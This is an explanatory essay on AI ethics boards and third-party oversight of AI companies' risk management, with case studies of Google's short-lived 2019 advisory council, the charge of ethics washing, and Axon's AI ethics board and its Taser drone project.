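# AI ethics boards and third-party oversight of AI risk management: what they can and cannot do

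## What ethics boards and outside reviewers are meant to do

An AI ethics board is a group that an organisation appoints to review or advise on how it develops or uses artificial intelligence (AI). Some boards consist of the organisation's own employees, while others include outside professors, lawyers or civil rights advocates. Most boards can only give an opinion, and very few can overrule the organisation.

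Ethics boards are one of several ways to check for harm that AI systems might do. Companies also employ specialists in law, safety and ethics, run internal audits, and let outsiders test their products. Checks by people who are neither employees nor customers of the organisation are usually called third-party oversight.

Ethics boards and outside reviewers check risk management, which is the work of identifying possible harms, assessing them, reducing them and monitoring what remains. Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Engineers and product managers do most of this work. Reviewers help them, challenge them or, occasionally, stop them.

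### From an idea to a release

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a program that reads patients' messages and moves the urgent ones to the top of a nurse's list.

A reviewer who comes in at the proposal stage can ask who gets hurt if the program ranks a message about chest pain below a request for a repeat prescription, and whether the company should build the program at all. The plan is still very easy to change. But there is nothing to test yet, so the reviewer has to rely on imagination and on records of what went wrong with similar products.

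Next the team collects old messages and trains a model on them. A lawyer might find that the hospitals had no right to hand the messages over. Someone who knows the patients might notice that nearly all the messages come from fluent English speakers, so the model may misjudge messages from everyone else.

Suppose testing then shows that the program misses 2 of every 100 urgent messages. A nurse who reads messages in order of arrival also reaches some of them too late, so the right comparison isn't obvious, and no measurement can settle how many misses are acceptable. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the difficulty of setting such thresholds as one reason why assessing AI risk is so hard.

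After testing, the company decides whether to sell the product. Schuett and his co-authors treat this as a decisive point because the company can still find a dangerous fault and hold the product back. Reviewers also have their best evidence by then, but their advice is hardest to follow because the company has already spent the money and promised the hospitals a date.

Review is still needed after the release, because the company will update the model and nurses may come to trust the ranking more than they did in the trial. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside checks on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

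### Who does the reviewing

Companies in finance and aviation commonly divide risk management into three lines of defence, a scheme that *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts to AI companies. The first line is the managers who build and sell the product, who are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialist staff, and the third is internal auditors.

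Specialist staff supply knowledge that the product team lacks, such as what a new law requires, how to define fairness for a particular use, or how to attack a safety filter. They also monitor and challenge what the team does. Schuett counts lawyers as specialist support if they only write opinions, but groups them with the managers if they are responsible for the company's compliance. The main worry about specialists comes from banking, where critics found that risk staff worked too close to the people chasing profits and took on their attitudes. Specialists may also fail to realise that they see only what the product team chooses to show them.

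Internal auditors check both the managers and the specialists. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit unit that reports directly to the board of directors and should have unrestricted access to internal information. A company can hire an outside firm to do all or part of this work, which eases doubts about independence but exposes more secrets. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages a similar arrangement. Signatories must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the assessing.

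Company announcements don't always make clear the difference between a board of directors and an ethics board. Directors legally govern the company and can replace the chief executive, block a partnership or set up an ethics board. They usually delegate detailed work to committees of their own members, such as an audit or risk committee, which can readily draw on the board's authority. The weakness of these committees is that directors from outside the company work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them, which is why Schuett thinks they need internal auditors as an independent ally.

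An ethics board has no fixed place in the scheme. Schuett suggests that it could share the internal auditors' role, provided it stays independent of management. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier think other parts of a company already serve every function of an ethics board, but they still favour having one as an extra layer of defence where the stakes are high.

In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed the three lines model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit alone is a little better. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units did. However, the sample was small, the finding concerns perceived risk, and none of the data came from AI companies.

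Outside reviewers include evaluators and auditors. An outside evaluator measures something about a system or the organisation behind it, such as whether a model can help a novice break into a computer network. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, lists three jobs for outside reviewers. They may confirm the company's own tests, by repeating them or by checking the reasoning. They may also test the system with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, such as a biologist's knowledge of pathogens. Supplying expertise can make a product safer, but it is barely oversight, because the outsider is helping the internal team do its own work.

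An auditor does more structured work, checking claims or practices against a stated standard, with access to the evidence, so that other people can rely on the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues distinguish between verification and evaluation within an audit. If the hospital company says its program misses 2 urgent messages in 100, verification means checking whether that is true. Evaluation could go further and measure how the program handles messages in Polish. They also propose grading audits by how much confidence each one justifies.

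Auditors need standards, but those for the most capable AI systems are limited. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted audit criteria detailed enough to use. The gap has since narrowed somewhat. In July 2026 an Australian government page presented *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science aimed partly at third-party evaluators. The guidance covers tests that a computer can score without direct human judgement, so an auditor assessing how a company's managers handle a safety warning needs other criteria.

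Researchers disagree about whether insiders or outsiders make better reviewers. Brundage and colleagues hold that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Schuett points out that external auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive projects, and that their audits usually cover only one point in time. Both seem right, because insiders may keep quiet about a fault that outsiders may never get to see.

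According to Brundage and colleagues, as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users had, and companies that did share non-public information could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in saying this. But the Frontier Model Forum, which has the opposite interest, describes with approval much the same arrangement, in which developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors based on what they judge useful.

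### Five choices in designing a board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier break the design of an ethics board into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They focus on developers of the most advanced AI systems and consider how much each option would reduce risk. Their answers are reasoned guesses based on a handful of boards and general corporate practice, so the framework is most useful as a list of what to examine in a board's design.

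An ethics board might advise the directors on research priorities, commercial strategy or mergers. It might also review particular releases, help with risk assessments, examine the company's risk management as a whole, interpret its published ethics principles, or give whistleblowers somebody to talk to. Strategic advice concerns decisions that affect every product, but the directors can ignore it. Reviewing releases addresses potential harm more directly, but it takes expertise and time that a part-time board may not have. Involving the board can even backfire, because the hospital company's engineers may look less carefully for hazards if they know the board will look too. If the board then does only a quick check, hazards may be missed.

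A board's legal structure probably matters most. An internal board is part of the company and its members are employees, so they understand how the company works, know whom to ask, and hear things informally. But they also depend on the people they review. Senior management can disband the board, members have little protection if they recommend something unwelcome, and their influence depends mainly on good relations with management or the directors. An external board is either a separate legal entity with a contract or a group of outsiders working under one. Its members can put the public's interest ahead of the company's with less to fear, and the contract can oblige the company to follow their decisions. But they get information late, and much of it is what the company chose to send. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a strong external board because it would limit their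 own freedom.

Some structures between internal and external boards try to combine inside knowledge with independence. Meta, for example, put a trust between itself and the board that rules on Facebook and Instagram content. Internal boards can also invite outsiders to their meetings, and external boards can send a member to sit in with a product team. These arrangements don't remove the trade-off, because a member who sits with engineers every week learns more about the product but also makes friends with them, which can weaken the member's independence.

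The company's directors can choose an ethics board's first members, or a special committee can take the time to do it carefully. The board is more independent if it chooses later members itself, because otherwise the company can gradually change the board's direction by filling vacancies. Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at had between 10 and 20 members. Large boards can take on more cases and include a wider range of backgrounds, while small ones agree more easily but are harmed more by a single conflict of interest. Most boards need technical, ethical and legal knowledge. Executives listen to senior people, which matters a lot when a board can only advise, but senior people are hard to recruit and often leave the actual work to juniors. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a serious reason to remove a member, and would never let a company remove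 members for the substance of their decisions.

Voting rules can decide whether a board acts at all. On a ten-member board, a two-thirds majority of all members is seven votes. If three members are away, the remaining seven must be unanimous, so one doubter can block a warning about the hospital program. Under a simple majority of those present, four votes would be enough. The problem is worse if the board can meet only when the company calls a meeting, because the company can then prevent a vote altogether.

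The larger choice is whether the board's decisions are binding. A company can ignore an advisory decision, but it must follow a binding one because a contract, its own charter or the law requires it to. Even a binding contract has limits, since a company that breaks it usually owes money but may be able to keep the product on sale. The contract might also let the company's directors override the ethics board, perhaps by a majority as large as the ethics board's own. Advisory boards can still apply pressure by publishing their views, their members can resign, and employees or shareholders may take up the cause. Schuett and colleagues think binding boards are likely to be more effective, and they add that a board with serious power needs someone to oversee it.

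A board also needs money, information and outside help. A company that pays a board directly can use the payments as leverage, so it is safer to fund the board several years in advance through an intermediary. The board also has reason to treat information from the company with some suspicion, because managers may leave things out, send documents late or bury the important page in a long file. It can cultivate its own contacts among the staff, but this takes time, and whistleblowers may exaggerate problems just as managers may understate them. The board can also pay a law firm or an audit firm for a second opinion, but if the company has already commissioned the same kind of review, the board will spend a lot for a modest gain.

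### Why advice is not yet accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than everyday usage, which applies the word to almost anything good in an organisation, and it can be checked against a real arrangement. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition also applies to AI oversight.

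Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some would say that explaining, questioning and judging are enough. Bovens includes consequences because their possibility distinguishes answering to somebody from volunteering information. Nobody has to suffer a penalty, and the consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation or a forum's use of a veto.

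Transparency and consultation both fail this test of accountability. A company can publish a hundred pages about its model without any particular body having the job of reading them and responding. Consultation feeds opinions into a decision before it is made, whereas accountability mostly looks back at what the actor did, although an actor who expects to answer for a decision will often behave better beforehand.

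In the hospital example, the ethics board reads the test results and advises the company to wait until the program does better with patients who write poor English. The company thanks the board and releases on schedule. It has no duty to say why, the board cannot demand an explanation, the board's judgement stays in a memo, and nobody faces any consequence. This would be consultation even if the company had taken the advice, because following one suggestion doesn't oblige it to answer for ignoring the next.

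A board that can only advise may still impose consequences on a company, because resignations make news and Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence. He also describes ombudsmen and audit offices that cannot enforce their findings but report to a minister or parliament that can act on them, an arrangement he calls diagonal accountability. An ethics board could work the same way if the company had to answer its questions and the board reported to directors, or to a regulator, with the power and the will to act.

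At most companies, an ethics board has less backing than a public audit office. A parliament backs the audit office and is separate from the agencies its auditors inspect. A company's directors, by contrast, have a legal duty to the company itself, and the press can only react to what it finds out. Board members can threaten to resign, but each can carry out that threat only once.

### Five questions for any arrangement

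Together, Bovens's conditions and the design choices raise five questions, which apply equally to outside auditors and ethics boards.

1. Who appoints the reviewers? A forum that the company selects and pays is only partly separate from the company. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee must not depend on the findings, but they add that an auditor on a fixed fee may still hope for the next contract. In other fields, rules on auditor independence typically treat a client as a possible threat once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are so few leading AI companies that their auditors may struggle to stay under such a limit.

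2. What may they see? Reviewers cannot question conduct they don't know about. With an AI model, access runs from sending it questions and reading the answers, as any user can, to inspecting its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Seeing the model is also not enough to judge the company. For that, reviewers need internal documents and conversations with staff, including staff whom management did not pick.

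3. What may they publish? If reviewers cannot enforce their judgement, publicity may be the only consequence available to them. Companies have fair reasons to keep some things back, since a detailed account of a weak safeguard helps people who want to break it. Brundage and colleagues would let the public see a summary or an edited version while directors, and sometimes regulators, get the full report. The difficulty is that a reader of the edited version can't tell whether a missing paragraph protected a secret or spared an embarrassment, so it matters who does the editing.

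4. What can they stop? A reviewer may be able to block a release, delay it, force the company to give reasons for going ahead, or do none of these. The answer should name the particular decision. A board with the final word on one kind of decision may have no say at all over whether the company builds a more dangerous product next year.

5. Who can end the arrangement? Appointment, access, publication rights and even a veto are worth little if the company can withdraw them the week after an unwelcome finding. Management can close an internal board whenever it likes. With an external board or an auditor, one has to find out how long the contract runs, who controls the money, and whether any law would require the company to find a replacement.

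## Google's advisory council of 2019 and the charge of ethics washing

On 26 March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to advise it on AI. Nine days later it closed the council, which had never met and so had given no advice that Google could take or ignore. For that reason the episode is not a clear-cut case of ethics washing, though many critics treat it as a standard one. Ethics washing means using ethics bodies or principles to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct.

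### Nine days in spring 2019

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had published a set of AI principles in June 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google supplied AI to the US military for analysing drone footage. The council's job was to help with hard cases under those principles, and *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) gives facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs and chief legal officer, announced the council at a conference run by MIT Technology Review. The magazine's article *Google appoints an "AI council" to head off controversy* (2019) reports that Walker said the council would have no set agenda and no veto, but that its reports would "help keep us honest".

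Six members attracted little controversy. They were Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy; Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician; De Kai, a computer scientist who works on language; Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI and AI ethics; Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher; and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. The other two were Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

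Google planned four council meetings during 2019, starting in April, and a published summary of the discussions. The members were unpaid (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, 2025). According to Bryson's *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), the council was to spend the whole day of its first meeting looking for faults in a draft policy on face recognition, at least a quarter of all the time Google expected from its members.

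Objections began on the day of the announcement. Gibbens seemed a tactless choice so soon after the Maven protests. Critics of James cited the Heritage Foundation's misinformation about climate change and her opposition to LGBTQ rights. The Japan Times (2019) reported that Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, writing on Twitter that the council was not "the right forum" for work on fairness, rights and inclusion.

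Two days later a group of employees published an open letter asking Google to remove James, whose views they called anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant, according to Fortune (2019). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) lists 2,476 Google signatories. The person who took credit for appointing James had defended the choice as "diversity of thought". Boing Boing (2019) reprinted the employees' reply that Google was endorsing James's views merely by giving her a seat. The employees also wrote that AI's harms tend to follow old patterns of discrimination, so the people most exposed to them belong at the centre of decisions.

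On 4 April Google told Vox that it was ending the council, and Piper (2019) broke the news in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

Google appointed the council's members and did not publish its criteria. Bryson later reported that Google's staff had privately said they wanted people who knew things the company didn't, came from varied backgrounds, would criticise bluntly, and would also listen and change their minds. If Google had published these criteria in March, its critics could at least have argued about whether James met them.

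Google announced no right for members to see documents or interview staff, so they would have seen only what Google chose to show them. Google would have published the summary of their discussions, though it encouraged members to share general lessons in their own work. The members could not stop anything Google did, and Google could end the council at any time. It did so in a short note at the top of the original announcement.

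### Bad choices or a bad design

MIT Technology Review asked experts in AI, technology and ethics what had gone wrong and published their answers as *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Several of them blamed the membership. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, complained that the council had only one philosopher and compared it to a council on AI law with a single lawyer. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted people with direct experience of the harms and proposed that Google pay communities to review its products. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, would have started by replacing the people who drew up the list of members. Pao also faulted Google for not telling members who their colleagues would be. Bryson's account partly supports this criticism, since the names came late, in an email that Bryson put off reading.

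Others thought the council's design would have failed whoever its members were. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said an ethics board needs real authority, published selection criteria and a clear description of its role, because otherwise the public can't tell whether it gives moral guidance or merely approves what the company does. Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness wanted the council to have the authority to refuse projects. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could affect a company that revises its products continuously. Meg Leta Jones, a professor at Georgetown University, said that serving on an ethics board is nobody's main job and that companies should face opponents with power instead of friendly partners.

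The choice of members better explains why the council ended when it did. The petitioners asked Google to remove James, not to give the council a veto. Without James, the council would probably have held its April meeting, although the complaints about Gibbens might have continued.

The council's design explains why one appointment could do so much damage. Google had told the public little about the council beyond its members' names, so people judged it by who was on it. A seat gave James standing but no power over any product, and the standing was what employees objected to. Google had also announced no procedure for removing or replacing a member, so it had to give in to the petition, defy it or close the council.

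Giving the council more power would not have made its membership acceptable, and a council with a veto and James on it would presumably have provoked a larger protest. A company that wants a strong board therefore has to decide how to choose members before it announces them. Some critics would still be unconvinced. The technology writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any panel's recommendation overriding market demands. Os Keyes, then a doctoral student, had no advice for Google and told readers to press their representatives for regulation.

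Keyes also took the episode as proof that organising works. Employees with no formal role in the council had more effect on Google in four days than its appointed advisers had in nine days.

Piper's report suggested a more modest reform, in a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019). A better board would meet more often and make specific public recommendations, and Google would say whether it had followed them and why. This is probably the most practical of the proposals, since Google could accept it without giving up control of any decision. It would also bring the board closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, because Google would have to explain its response.

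### Ethics in place of law

The general case against ethics boards predates Google's council. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that companies and governments often turn to ethics because it is easier than making or obeying law. One of Wagner's examples is DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. At a conference, a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company was acting and blamed the data scandal on the British government.

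Wagner's main example is the European Commission, which wanted AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so it was unclear why the Commission would not simply apply it. Wagner feared that guidelines would turn rights into ideals that companies could choose whether to follow. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them. Wagner argued that, in practice, companies might have to violate the rights often and publicly before anyone made those rights enforceable.

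Wagner doesn't want to abandon ethics, and proposes six minimum criteria for taking an ethical scheme seriously:

1. It involves everyone with a stake in the technology, early and regularly.
2. It provides for independent oversight from outside.
3. It makes clear why decisions came out as they did.
4. It has a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them.
5. It does not substitute ethics for fundamental or human rights.
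6. It explains how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

Google's council would have done badly on several of these. Its members would have joined after Google had drafted its face recognition policy, and they could have advised on the policy but not overseen it. Google's AI principles did provide a written list of standards, but Google could rewrite them on its own.

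Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, sat on the 52-member expert group that wrote the European guidelines, which came out four days after Google closed its council. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members from companies and their lobbying associations and four experts in ethics in *No red lines*. Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando were assigned to list things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, and automatically identifying people by their faces. Industry members pushed to delete the term "red lines", and the final text described tensions between principles that developers should weigh.

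Metzinger called this ethics washing, by which he meant that companies keep an ethical debate going to delay or prevent legislation. That motive is hard to prove, but the delay was real and gave companies time, whether or not anyone had planned it. The expert group also had to advise on possible laws, and it had suspended that discussion the previous November for fear of finishing the guidelines late.

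Other parts of the story fit the charge less well. Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world, though he called them a compromise "of which I am not proud" in an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. A section on long-term risks from very capable AI was also removed, but partly under pressure from academics. Floridi, who had just lost his seat on Google's council, and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The European Union also went on to pass its AI Act, which bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk, including some that score citizens, so the ethics debate didn't prevent binding law, although it may have delayed it.

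Company influence can also reach experts long before they join a board. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, by Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, describes a law scholar who refused to be ethics adviser to a surveillance project and later found her name in its successful grant application. It also describes a doctoral student whose team, which includes a large technology firm, promised to implement his ethical recommendations but argues them away or ignores them. The first story is based on a real case and the second only loosely on other research, so they illustrate how such influence works but not how common it is.

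Herzog and colleagues distinguish ethics washing from a less visible effect of funding, which is that sponsors influence what scholars study. An institute with industry money may work on how to use self-driving cars accountably and never ask whether anyone needs them. This can happen without anyone suppressing a finding, and the individual researcher may not notice. Metzinger made a similar complaint about a Facebook-funded ethics institute in Munich. Magnus Rattray, who directed a data science institute in Manchester, told a conference that technology companies should pay tax and let governments fund such centres, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation*. Herzog and colleagues propose that academics agree among themselves which work to refuse, though they admit that policing one's colleagues has proved difficult.

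Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) goes much further, claiming that technology companies typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp the latest project. A collection of bad cases can't establish that this is what companies usually do.

### What critics of ethics boards may miss

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing is on the rise but thinks its critics have started to attack moral philosophy itself, as if it were the same as the boards and voluntary schemes that companies set up. Bietti finds three mistakes in this "ethics bashing": critics reduce ethics to public relations, assume people must choose between it and political representation and organising, and dismiss it as ivory-tower theory. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way of inquiring into what people should do, and thinks people can use it to question any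 arrangement, including a company's decision to regulate itself through an ethics board.

That is a good defence of moral philosophy, and Wagner's own criteria rely on moral judgements about what people are owed. It is a much weaker defence of ethics boards, because a company can ignore even excellent advice.

*Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) cautions that criticism of AI can become a way for people to avoid responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems reproduce. That may well be true, but it is a separate question from whether a company listens to its advisers.

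Bryson argues more directly for the value of advice. Bryson wrote that the council was a group of people unlike those Google employed, not an ethics board, and was never supposed to control the company. Governments are slow, and until they act, a company's own policy is part of the public's protection. The Google staff Bryson met seemed deeply disturbed by what face recognition could do. Bryson had wanted to ask whether the draft policy also covered other ways of learning about individuals, such as from their posture, the sound of their voice or the movement of their pen on a tablet. Advisers without a veto could still expose a serious gap in a policy by asking a question like that.

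Bryson had accepted a seat on the council and was likely to think well of it, but her argument is sound within limits. Advice helps most when a company hasn't made up its mind and lacks knowledge that the adviser has. It helps much less when the company understands the harm and would lose money by preventing it. Jake Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society distinguished two meanings of ethics in his answer to MIT Technology Review. One is the daily work of finding and reducing bad consequences, which companies readily accept. The other is deciding that a product line shouldn't exist, a prospect he thinks terrifies them. An advisory council might do the daily work well and still have no influence on whether a product should exist.

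People who join weak boards often say that somebody worse would otherwise take the seat. Herzog and colleagues answer that this reasoning could justify taking part in almost anything. Whether it holds in a given case depends on whether the board changes any decisions, which one can investigate.

### Evidence of a sham

Biddle and colleagues try to make the charge of ethics washing testable. They define it as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting sufficiently in line with the signal, and they leave out intentions because outsiders can't observe them. They argue that an ethics office is merely symbolic if it has no power inside the organisation. To have power, it must help the organisation cope with uncertainty, be hard to replace, and be so involved in other units' work that the work would quickly suffer without it. Google's council fails this test, since there is no sign that closing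 it disrupted anything.

But the test can't distinguish a sham board from a weak one. Honest managers might consult a board and sometimes follow its advice, yet still be able to close it without disrupting the company. Biddle and colleagues concede that a powerless office may do some good and that a company with one isn't necessarily ethics washing. They also point out that a company can give an office power without being sincere. It might require ethical review of every system but waive the review whenever a deadline is close.

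The best evidence of whether a board is genuine would be the records of particular decisions. A weak but genuine board receives plans while they can still change, gets an answer when the company rejects its advice, and sometimes changes a plan to the company's disadvantage. A sham board mostly hears about finished decisions and gets no answer to its advice, while the company goes on advertising the board. A changed product proves little by itself, because managers may have meant to change it anyway. Dated drafts from before and after the advice would be much better, as would testimony from members who have left, as most of the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, did in 2022.

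Investigators can also ask whether the board has ever refused a project, how large its budget is, who can dismiss its members, and whether former employees may criticise the company. Biddle and colleagues count a refusal to answer as evidence too. A company that advertises its ethics board takes on a duty to answer serious questions about it, so its silence is some reason to suspect that the board is a sham. Trade secrets might excuse part of that silence, but the company could still let an outside auditor read the records.

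Almost none of this evidence exists for Google's council. Biddle and colleagues consider it a good example of ethics washing through a symbolic office, and its design was certainly weak. However, Google said openly that the council would have no veto, and by Bryson's account the company had a real draft policy ready for a full day of criticism. The council closed too early for anyone to prove or refute the charge that it was a sham.

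### How Google reviews AI now

The council was to advise on Google's AI principles, which Google has since changed. In February 2025 it removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance (Fortune, 2025). The 2018 text had ruled out weapons, other technologies mainly intended to injure people, surveillance that breaks international norms, and anything likely to cause overall harm, according to Data Center Dynamics. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the new version, Google cited global competition and national security. Senator Markey's office objected in a letter that the post did not mention the dropped promises. Google now promises to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of particular work substantially outweigh the risks. That assessment leaves far more to the reviewer's judgement than a ban on weapons,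 which a reviewer could check a project against fairly easily.

Google's employees now make the most important decisions. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, and expert risk reviews and other forums cover the many products built on them. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council advises on long-term risks and opportunities. Its members are senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so some of them can act on their own advice, unlike the eight outsiders of 2019. Outsiders now mainly test models. For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research.

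DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (August 2026) that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Their fear is reasonable, because specialists need to be near the engineers to learn about problems early, and a lobbying department has an incentive to prefer favorable findings.

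The new principles have already caused a dispute inside the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned, describes a failed campaign to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. Turner writes that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, insisted that the AI principles "haven't changed". The account comes from the losing side, but the governance forums listed in Google's 2026 report include no outside body that could have judged who was right.

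## Axon's AI Ethics Board, 2018 to 2022

Unlike Google's council, Axon's ethics board met and gave advice, some of which the company followed. Axon makes the Taser, which fires barbed probes and uses an electric current to make a person's muscles contract, and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. The board advised Axon for four years, until nine members resigned in June 2022 over a plan to put drones armed with Tasers in schools.

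### How the board worked

Axon set up the board in April 2018 to advise it on AI products for the police. The board could not approve or reject products, according to its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon chose the first members after consulting a few of them. They then suggested others, whom the board ratified. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers, people with careers in policing, and Miles Brundage, who later worked on audits of AI companies. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University (NYU), was an original member and became the chair.

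Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined. About 40 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote to the new board that no safeguard could make live face recognition on body cameras acceptable. They also wrote that ethical review would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities. The board reprinted the letter in its report and admitted that it was less diverse than it should be.

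Each member could earn $15,000 a year, from a $5,000 retainer and $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Some declined the meeting fees or gave them to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 towards the costs of the Policing Project, a centre at NYU's law school directed by Friedman, which drafted the board's agendas and reports. These sums were probably too small to make resigning difficult for senior professionals.

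Meetings usually ran over two days, with Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, and product staff attending. At first Axon spent so long presenting its plans that members had little time to discuss them, and in one case members heard about a product only shortly before the meeting where they were supposed to consider it. Axon then began sending briefings in advance and timing the meetings to fit its product schedule. As of June 2019, Axon had never refused the board information.

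In return, members signed non-disclosure agreements. They couldn't discuss products in development or anything Axon dropped, but they could speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public. The board therefore couldn't warn the public about a secret plan, and the public might never learn of plans it had talked Axon out of. Axon could waive these limits, and in the board's first year it did whenever members wanted to tell journalists something the agreements arguably covered.

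Axon also made six written promises to the board. The most important was that members could discuss any new technology with substantial ethical risks while Axon was considering it, and again before launch. None of the promises gave the board a veto or required Axon to keep the board in place.

### Advice that Axon took

In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to develop products that match faces against a database. Members had considered three fairly benign uses: identifying a driver who has forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local most-wanted list. They concluded that the technology made too many mistakes when used on body cameras, and that it made more mistakes with people of colour, women and young people.

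They also disliked talk of "accuracy", because a system that misses fewer faces generally flags more of the wrong people. A false alarm does little harm in a search for a missing person with dementia, but it may lead an officer to treat a passer-by as a wanted criminal. Axon agreed not to go ahead because of the state of the technology at the time, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*.

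Axon lost little by that decision at the time. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, and camera batteries could not have powered continuous scanning through an officer's shift. Smith (2025) later wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that police agencies had wanted the feature, so Axon may have given up some future sales.

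The board's influence is easier to see in a case from 2020, when Axon had a new feature that let the public capture web pages and social media posts and send them to the police as evidence. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos, over-policing and the protection of people who report police misconduct, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. Axon withdrew the feature. It also adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations for its first product with an automated licence-plate reader. The board separately called for industry-wide regulation of such readers, and in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine who left partly credited their own influence for Axon's support for such laws.

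Members kept telling Axon that its real customers were the communities that police serve. Axon responded by hiring a vice-president of community impact and setting up a Community Advisory Coalition, where local leaders commented on its products. The idea may not have spread far through the rest of the business. Friedman told the Associated Press that trying to change Axon's thinking was "a painful struggle", as reported in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

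Most of this account comes from the board's members and the centre that staffed it, and they had an interest in believing their work mattered. But they acknowledged that Axon had rejected other advice, and a withdrawn feature is a specific result that Axon could have disputed.

### A year's work on a police drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. Handheld Tasers then had a range of at most 25 feet, so officers facing somebody with a weapon often used guns instead. A drone could deliver the shock while the officer stayed at a safe distance, and the person might live. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the members' deliberations. Several members thought some uses, such as crowd control at protests, didn't deserve consideration. The board considered only a police pilot for situations in which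 approaching a person would endanger an officer.

Before voting, the members designed the safest pilot they could. Among their conditions were these:

- A human operator decides on every shot and cannot give the drone a standing instruction to fire.
- The weapon stays locked until a supervisor confirms that firing complies with the rules.
- The local legislature authorises the police to use the drone (one member thought an internal police policy was enough).
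- The public can see video of each incident, with redactions.
- Independent experts audit any aiming software for bias.
- Axon can disable the drones of a customer who misuses them.

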